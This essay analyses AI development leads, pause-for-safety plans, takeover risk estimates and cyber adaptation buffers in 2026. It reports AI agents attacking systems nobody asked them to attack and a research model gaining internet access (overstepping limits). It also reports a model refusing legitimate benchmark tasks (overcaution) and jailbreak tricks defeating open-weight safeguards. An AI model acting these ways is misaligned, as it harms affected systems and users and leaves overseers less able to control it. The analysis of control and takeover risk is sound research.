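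A month earlier, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but automation may have advanced since Google made the assessment. The two companies' reports could also both be accurate, since each describes its own research.

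The effect on a lead depends on what the follower does. For example, if the frontier is rising by 14 ECI points a year, a follower six months behind the leader is seven points behind. The table shows the position one year after the leader's pace doubles, in three cases.

| Follower's response | Gap in ability | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace on the same day | 7 points | 3 months | 3 months |
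| Repeats the leader's path six months later | 14 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Keeps its old pace | 21 points | 9 months | 18 months |

In the middle row, the lag is still six months, but the follower is twice as far behind in ability. The gap of fourteen points is larger than the one between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out ten months apart, so six months would now separate the two companies by more than a whole former generation of models. For a danger that depends on being ahead, the leader's position is much stronger. For a danger that depends on reaching a fixed level of ability, the follower still gets there six months after the leader, but successive dangerous levels arrive twice as fast, so society has to prepare for more of them at once.

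The middle row is plausible if followers can rent AI research tools about as good as the leader's earlier ones, or download them as open weights. The last row becomes more likely if the tools help only when combined with the leader's compute and unpublished methods. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, suggesting that a leader with better models could deploy more and better automated researchers and so widen its efficiency advantage.

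Progress could become more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, interprets it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic stated on 10 November, in an amended share-offering document, that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expects from future models. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A six-month lead would then be worth far more than any past lead.

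Forethought gives a reason to doubt the naive extrapolation, which is that AI researchers may find fewer of the scale-dependent methods behind much of the past progress if compute is the scarce input. It also gives a reason to take the extrapolation seriously, since much larger runs could open up methods that nobody can test today. The past would then be a poor guide to how many such methods there are.

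### Costlier reinforcement learning, withheld models and open weights

Reinforcement learning may slow the leader but also make it harder to copy. A developer that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its total budget. Once the share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, uses this kind of reasoning to predict that growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That length had been growing about 10-fold a year. METR's findings at Anthropic show no such slowdown by October 2026.

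How the leader divides its compute matters to followers because distillation mainly replaces pre-training. Suppose distillation cuts pre-training compute fivefold. If the leader used 90 units on pre-training and 10 on reinforcement learning, the follower needs 18 + 10 = 28 units, a 3.6-fold saving. If the leader used 50 on each, the follower needs 10 + 50 = 60 units, a 1.7-fold saving. Estimates of r based on models from 2023 to 2025 may therefore be too high for later models.

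When the leading company withholds models, its true lead is larger than public releases show. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 also suspects that American companies were holding back their best models that summer because the law on releases was unclear. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users. If the rate of progress has doubled, each month of delay hides about 2.3 ECI points instead of 1.2. Lags measured from public releases would then understate the leader's advantage by more every year, and governments that rely on them would think followers are closer than they are.

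Limits on open weights would affect the weakest followers most. In the example with three developers, the individual waits 17 months if the mid-sized company publishes its model and 41 months if it doesn't. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving vetted researchers controlled access instead of publishing the parameters. Because the strongest open-weight models come from China, a ban that applied only to American developers would hardly change the individual's wait. Two or three Chinese companies could lengthen it by keeping their next models closed, for safety or to earn more from them.

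## The plan to spend a lead on making AI safe

A developer that is months ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while and still be first. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed a plan in which a careful company or government gets ahead, then uses its lead to make sure its most capable systems do what people intend before less careful rivals build systems as strong. They want to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended and is capable enough to take control away from people.

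The plan rests on six premises:

1. A careful developer is ahead.
2. It can tell by how much.
3. Its lead is long enough for the safety work.
4. A month of safety work on systems near the dangerous level is worth more than a month of work earlier on.
5. Slowing down doesn't hand the lead to someone less careful.
6. When followers reach the same level, they don't recreate the danger.

Several supporters of the plan doubt at least one of these, and would add a law or a treaty to make up for it.

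### The plan in its supporters' terms

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, compared AI development to racing through a minefield. Every player hopes to be ahead, but one that moves too fast can set off a mine that harms them all. Cautious developers have to move quickly enough that nobody can overpower them with stronger AI, and slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves. Karnofsky wrote that cautious developers must together stay strong enough to contain the incautious ones, but he did not say how many months of lead that would take.

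In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave specific lengths of time for such a plan. He sorted plans by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment, which largely determines how much time is available.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | about ten years |
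| B | The US government, which makes its companies' lead a top security priority | one to three years |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead | part of a lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small group of staff inside a company that doesn't slow down | almost none |

Greenblatt tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. These are one researcher's guesses, and the difference between them reflects greater effort under Plan A as well as more time.

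Plan C is the clearest example of spending a lead. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the non-profit AI Futures Project, developed it further in a draft that *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises. They assume a responsible leader whose competitors would overtake it within one to twelve months if it stopped. The leader keeps improving its systems until they are capable enough, in principle, to take over both AI research and safety work from people. It then pauses and spends most of its lead making those systems trustworthy, but saves some so that they have time to do their own work safely after the handover. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of Plan C.

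*AI 2027*, a scenario that Larsen wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others, describes one such decision. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By autumn 2027 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to slow down, and the story has two endings, each of which begins with a 6 to 4 vote.

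In the ending where the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, shuts the system down and trains a more transparent replacement. The new system speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the old one. This takes the company about a month and narrows its lead. The president then uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they don't recommend this course.

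Dario Amodei's proposal depends more on law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, thresholds that require better safety for more capable models, and a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

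Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that it can set an example that rivals feel pressure to follow. He writes that his strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

The lead that counts is the lead over the nearest developer that would take less care. If the two strongest companies are equally careful, the gap between them hardly matters, but their lead over a less careful third company does.

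By this standard it is hard to say whether anyone in 2026 has a usable lead, since the leading American companies were only weeks apart early in the year. It is also hard to say which of them is careful enough. Amodei (2026) wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September partly because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a leader that is willing to slow down for several months, but that leans towards going ahead and accepts a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning. They expect real companies to behave less reasonably.

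The characters in *AI 2027* know that DeepCent is two months behind, but a real company would have only a range of estimates. Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag ran from two months to eight. They were also backward-looking, whereas a company planning a pause needs to know how long its rivals will take to catch up, which nobody can observe in advance. The leader also knows how long it has kept its own models unreleased, but not how long its rivals have kept theirs.

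A company that overestimates its lead could be overtaken while it pauses. Suppose a company believes it is six months ahead, plans a five-month pause and keeps one month in reserve. If its lead is really three months, a less careful rival passes it two months before the pause ends. A company that allows for this risk will pause for less time than its lead would permit, so uncertainty reduces how much of the lead it spends on safety.

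### How much time developers have spent

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how much time the safety work needs, but all their figures are long compared with measured leads. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small takes many years. The best Chinese models in 2026 had measured lags of mostly four to eight months, and the forecast lag for matching Claude Mythos Preview was roughly nine to eleven months. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and even twelve months would only reach the bottom of his range.

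Companies' pauses so far have been much shorter still. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause of about two weeks in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The two pauses add up to about 25 days.

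The September pause also shows that American companies have only small leads over one another. On 30 September, a day before the pause ended, Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. The eleven-day pause can't have caused this, since Google must have been preparing its model for months. But a rival could catch up with a company in OpenAI's position during even a short pause.

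Anthropic has since committed more time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident caused the delay, and Anthropic plans to use the time to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its American rivals by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead. Six weeks is an eighth of a twelve-month lead over China, or a quarter of a six-month one.

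Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that, once AI starts improving itself quickly, only six more generations of Claude will separate today's models from a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. The waits that Amodei proposes for the law would add up to much more:

| Wait per generation | Total over six generations |
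|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 12 months |
| 90 days | 18 months |

These totals are upper limits, because a company can continue research with its previous model while it waits. The longer waits would provide roughly the year or two that Amodei wants. They could also use up the whole lead over China if only American companies had to wait and Chinese companies kept their pace.

### Why the last months may be worth the most

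The plan's supporters can reply that a month of safety work will achieve more when AI systems do most of it. Amodei thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying 2023's models to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those dangers directly. Greenblatt and Larsen add that the later a company pauses, the more work its systems can do during the pause.

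How far AI can stretch a short lead depends on how much of the work still needs people. Let h be the share that only people can do, at human speed, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

Take s = 50, the speed at which the AI researchers in *AI 2027* think compared with humans. A six-month pause would then produce the following amount of work:

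| Share of work that needs people | Overall speed-up | Equivalent of a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 year |
| 25% | 3.8-fold | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 8.5-fold | 4.2 years |
| 3% | 20-fold | 10 years |

By this calculation, a six-month lead could provide the year or two Amodei asks for, even if people still did a quarter to a half of the work. It would provide Lifland's many years only if people had very little left to do. That is hard to imagine for safety research, which is meant to find out whether the AI can be trusted. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the bottleneck, because a company would have to hold its AI systems back until people had checked the systems' results. Lifland has considered companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI and still doesn't think a reliable method is only a year or two away.

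Waiting for the most valuable moment also requires recognising it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents do over three days' worth of research for each day's worth done by the company's human staff. Greenblatt and Larsen estimate that the period in which AI systems could cause serious problems starts when AI research labour is sped up roughly threefold. The two numbers measure different things, since three days of output from agents may be worth less than three days from people, but companies may be closer to that period than their plans assume. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. At that pace, a company that noticed the danger two weeks late would already have made two years' worth of progress past the point where it should have stopped. Greenblatt and Larsen predict that companies will continue past the right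 stopping point.

They also name cases in which a company should slow down earlier. If it has a large lead, it can pause more than once. If its security is poor and its rivals progress mainly by stealing its models and methods, it loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early, because the rivals slow down too. Distillation and published methods have a similar but weaker effect. How much of its lead a company loses by pausing early therefore depends on how much of its rivals' progress comes from copying.

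Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. A pause in the last few months before the dangerous level would leave little time to negotiate.

### What competition does to caution

The plan's hardest premise to defend is that slowing down won't let a less careful developer take the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity between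 teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can win only by choosing caution below s − Δ. Its payoff from overtaking is therefore at most s − Δ, and its payoff from letting the leader win is s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays if

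s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which means s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader will therefore be no more cautious than Δ ÷ e. With total enmity (e = 1), its caution equals Δ, so it spends exactly its lead. If the lead is 0.2, the AI then has only a 20% chance of being safe. At e = 0.4 the chance rises to 50%, and at e = 0.2 the leader can be fully cautious. In this model, halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

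More teams make the outcome worse, and so does more information. If n teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, each chooses caution μ ÷ (n × e). If they know every team's capability, average caution falls to μ ÷ ((n + 1) × e). With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, caution is 50% without information and averages 33% with it. Information lowers caution because a team that knows a rival is just behind cuts its caution sharply, while a team that doesn't know has less reason to.

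This result complicates the plan, because a developer has to know it is ahead in order to use its lead. Real developers can't go back to not knowing where they stand, since anyone can look up benchmark scores. The model also leaves out things that matter in practice, since it assumes a single race with one winner and teams that know exactly how dangerous their systems are. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could tell each of them how careful the others are being, which might make it easier to slow down together.

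In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the teams all understand the danger but cut corners because they fear losing. In a 2025 interview summarised by Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Karnofsky rejected the common view that all AI developers would like to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, some rivals would carry on at full speed even if the leader stopped, because they think the danger is small. Reducing enmity between teams wouldn't change their minds, and a careful leader could rely only on its lead or on the law.

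### Does seeking a lead cause the race?

Critics object that the plan gives every company that considers itself careful a reason to speed up, because it has to get ahead before it has a lead to spend, and its rivals respond. Amodei partly agrees, writing that his strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach, and he says the company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up, or what its rivals would have done without it.

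Suppose that, without the careful company, a careless developer would be the first to reach a dangerous level of ability, in month 12. The careful company pushes harder and gets there in month 6. Its success shows that the level is reachable and reveals something about the method, so the careless developer gets there in month 10. The careful company gains four months to study a system at the dangerous level, but everyone else has two fewer months before a careless developer has one too.

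Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more those four months are worth than the two lost ones. The trade gets worse the faster followers copy. If the careless developer arrived in month 7, the trade would yield one month of safety work for five months lost. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 led DeepSeek's R1 by about four months, which is close to the first case. That lead was too short for much safety work, even if OpenAI had wanted to use it that way.

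Greenblatt and Larsen discuss giving up the lead altogether. A responsible leader could stop improving its systems, put all its resources into safety and let rivals overtake it, then hand its results to whoever was in front. They call this self-immolation. It would also be a believable warning to governments, because the leader would be giving up so much. They consider it very unlikely, because chief executives will want to stay ahead, and the rivals might not use the results. But they think it quite plausible that people will one day see it as the obviously right choice.

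Slowing down may hurt a company less than its executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, according to Parekh. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially since the delay was only one of several announcements, but investors evidently didn't treat a six-week wait as a disaster.

### Laws and treaties

A company that holds back voluntarily risks falling behind a domestic rival within weeks. If a law made every leading American company wait, the relevant lead would be the one over China, which is several months. This is the main advantage of Amodei's proposal over a company acting alone, and it is roughly the step from Plan C towards Plan B.

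Rival companies have said they are willing to slow down. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei's September call, while policymakers disagreed about what to do. Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, agreed within hours, but that Nvidia's chief executive dissented and Washington then called the idea a hoax. None of the companies had to give up anything to state their support.

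Lifland objects that even a law binding all American companies would provide far too little time, because the lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks the work needs. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It centers on an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, calls a verified deal between the two countries the least bad plan he knows of. He expects even a slowed-down AI industry to transform the world, with the economy potentially doubling every year.

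Amodei considers a complete stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his September essay, he proposes that companies make commitments first, then that democracies coordinate, and finally that the United States seek coordination with China. Lifland would instead pause first, negotiate hard, and resume developing AI only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

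The disagreement is mainly about how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows, and whether the two governments could verify each other's compliance, which nobody has tried at this scale. A law and a slightly longer lead might be enough if the work takes a year or two. If it takes ten years, no measured lead is nearly long enough, and the choice is between an agreement and accepting the risk.

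### Lengthening the lead

A government can also try to make the lead longer. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which slow a follower gradually. By the estimate in the previous section, halving a follower's compute adds two to four months to the time it needs to catch up. Anthropic's delay is partly meant to protect its weights from theft. Theft would end a lead of any length at once, so security protects the lead without extending it.

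In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent gets close to the American company OpenBrain by stealing the weights of one of its earlier models. Once DeepCent loses its spies, it has to train its own models with about 10% of the world's compute, and the gap becomes more likely to widen. Even so, American officials think a two-month lead is too short for a slowdown, and they consider protecting the lead through sabotage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present these as frightening possibilities.

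A longer lead may make the trailing country more willing to negotiate an agreement and the leading country less willing. In the scenario, China wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing the race, but the American government prefers to extend its advantage and doesn't respond. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using AI to develop better ways of verifying that a country is keeping to a deal, which would help whether a longer lead makes an agreement more or less likely.

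### When the followers arrive

Even if the leader finishes its safety work in time, its lead eventually runs out. A less careful developer then reaches the same level of ability, and its system may be as dangerous as the leader's would have been without that work. Misalignment is an absolute danger in the sense used earlier, so a better and safer system elsewhere doesn't remove it. The safer system could help stop the dangerous one, but only if somebody has arranged for that in advance.

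Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways in which things could still end well:

- The leader gives its safety methods to its competitors, and they use them.
- The leader improves so quickly that the competitors no longer matter.
- Governments stop the competitors, or require them to use the safety methods.
- The leader sabotages the competitors' projects.

Sharing the methods is by far the least drastic option, but competitors who are racing hard won't use them if they make a system much more expensive to build or much worse in performance. Karnofsky was worried even about a 10% penalty, because there could be many developers and any one of them might refuse to accept it. The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports the same concern, since caution in it always slows a developer down.

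Outracing everybody also becomes harder once the leader has paused. In Plan C the leader has used most of its lead by then, so it has perhaps a month or two left to get out of reach. It would have to do this with systems it has only just decided to trust, while still spending extra resources to keep them safe.

Regulation takes longer to prepare than the lead lasts. Congress had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act seven months after a House committee approved it, and CAISI estimates that the US lead over China is about that long. A government that wants rules in place when followers catch up therefore has to start writing them well before the leader pauses. American rules also would not bind the Chinese companies most likely to catch up next.

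Open-weight models make the problem worse. If the first follower publishes its weights, anyone with enough chips could run a system at the dangerous level, not just a few companies. The leader's safety methods would then have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, which is harder to achieve than persuading one rival to adopt them.

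## The plan to use a lead to prepare defences

While only a few closed models have a dangerous ability, everyone else has time to prepare before anyone can use it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, called this period the adaptation buffer in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Developers can keep working at full speed under this plan, whereas the plan to spend a lead requires the leader to slow down. But thousands of software companies, hospitals and public agencies have to act in time, and most of them have never built an AI model.

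### Preparing instead of withholding

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed indefinitely keeping terrorists from getting AI they could misuse. Their plan was to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build safeguards into models. Toner shares their worry but thinks such a regime would fail and would restrict people's freedom, because each level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce so quickly. A regulator can monitor the strongest models by watching the few computing clusters able to train them, but keeping everyone from getting AI with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, means watching more people every year.

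She asks readers to imagine that atomic bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because bombs depend on a scarce material.

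The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. Let P be that date, A the date of the first model with the ability, and W the date when it becomes widely available. Then

buffer = (W − A) + (A − P).

W − A is close to the lag behind the leading models, and A − P is the advance warning. Toner wants to lengthen both by delaying open releases for a limited time and testing models for early signs of dangerous abilities.

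If a developer keeps a new ability secret, outsiders learn of it only after A, and the warning term becomes negative. Secrecy can therefore protect a lead while using up the buffer. The buffer doesn't require careful followers, because the plan assumes that somebody careless will get the ability.

Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

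### The steps between a capability and harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps to show where preparation can help. The table applies these steps to one of the paper's examples, a terrorist attack on essential services.

| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can attack computer systems | Training the model to refuse such requests |
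| Diffusion | Other people get access to the model | Releasing it in stages, or only through the company's servers |
| Use | Terrorists use it against a power grid | Avoidance: international agreements to prosecute attackers, better detection of intruders |
| Initial harm | The grid goes down | Defence: AI that finds and repairs flaws, networks for sharing warnings |
| Impact | Hospitals lose power and people die | Remedy: backup power, rehearsed restarts of the grid |

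Adaptation covers the last three steps. It takes as given which abilities exist and who has them, so it can still work after a developer has published a model's weights. Measures at the first two steps get harder to enforce as the number of developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues report that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

They also explain why societies adapt slowly even when some people understand the danger. Others have to learn about it too, organisations need money and skilled staff, and countries often have to cooperate. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were well known.

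### Cyber security from April to August 2026

The clearest test of this plan so far began in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on an index that mostly measures how well models build exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

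Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, offered a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and ran its own early-access programme, Daybreak. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

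Defenders used the time to look for flaws in their own software. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 in critical programs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 22 security flaws found with Opus 4.6, the earlier Anthropic model. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 more, according to a Mozilla statement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

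Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change both to stronger models and to the team's better methods for directing them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can find many of the same flaws without such models, though Mozilla's record suggests they hadn't been finding them nearly as fast.

The buffer ended, or mostly ended, within five months, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Z.ai's own figures, in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

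| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks finished in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Its ExploitBench score is close to the one CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but different testers produced the two results, and the longer lag Barry reports would put GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview. It is therefore still disputed whether an open-weight model has fully matched the April jump.

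Defenders who relied on the trend would have expected closed models to reach Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, seven months later than they did. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for more than two months.

### Attacks between a fix and its arrival

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Many projects publish their code, so an attacker can read a fix before it reaches users. Security specialists call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival to users the patch gap.

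In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this gap to attack Firefox. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Once a user opened a web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer.

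The research cost more than $100,000 in total, including building a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay some of that too. The team spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser and failed to break it. They reported one unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

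Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. If an attack takes two days to prepare and a version stays current for seven, users are exposed for about five days of every week. Attacking every weekly version for a year would cost about $52,000 at the measured price, which many criminal groups could afford.

Hiding the source code is only a partial defence. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is private. An attacker needs only one usable fix per release, so GLM-5.3's 6 out of 6 isn't a better result than Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18.

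Each of the many fixes in 2026 therefore protects people who install it but also reveals the flaw to anyone who wants to attack people who haven't. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn thinks flaws are now found and repaired fast enough, and that the hard part left is getting the repairs installed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users sooner.

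### Do open models arm the defenders?

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, argues that such models strengthen defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Delangue says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai also argues, Baptista and Chen report, that small security teams and volunteer programmers need strong tools as much as the large organisations to which closed-model companies choose to give access.

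Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. One day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Foreign defenders who relied on those models suddenly lost access to them. Closed models can also refuse legitimate work. When the non-profit SaferAI tested Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark. A company checking its own network might have the same problem.

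Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who run a model on their own machines avoid the monitoring a provider would do. In June a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

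Delangue is probably right about organisations like his own, which have the staff to use a new model the day it is released, but most potential victims don't. An open release gives attackers and defenders the model at the same time, and whichever side can use it sooner gains more. A developer can compensate for defenders' slowness by giving them access first, and still publish the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, but its security partners had only two weeks of early access.

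The length of that head start matters because the developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them. With a closed model, the company can watch for misuse, ban accounts, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. These measures all depend on controlling access, as AISI explains, so the company loses them once other people have copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after download, but users can often undo it cheaply. Even on an unaltered GLM-5.3, simple tricks got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated attacks run by Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor. The same tricks failed against Claude.

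Waiting too long to publish a model is easier to correct than publishing it too early, which a developer cannot undo. The model may also become more dangerous after release. Toner warns that someone could invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Where months are enough

Browsers are close to the best case for a short buffer because one organisation controls each browser's code, AI can do much of the searching and repairing, and automatic updates can reach most users within days. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in a month, and Chrome withstood an attack on which researchers spent about $100,000. Defenders of software like this can do a lot in five months, although the Firefox result shows that this doesn't make the software safe.

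Older equipment is much harder to protect. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes an industry commenter, Gallagher, who expects cheap hacking models to do the most damage to networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, because their owners often don't know what they have and rarely update it. A hospital with such equipment is unlikely to replace it in five months, but it could buy backup power and rehearse working without its computers. A short buffer therefore favours measures that limit damage over those that prevent break-ins.

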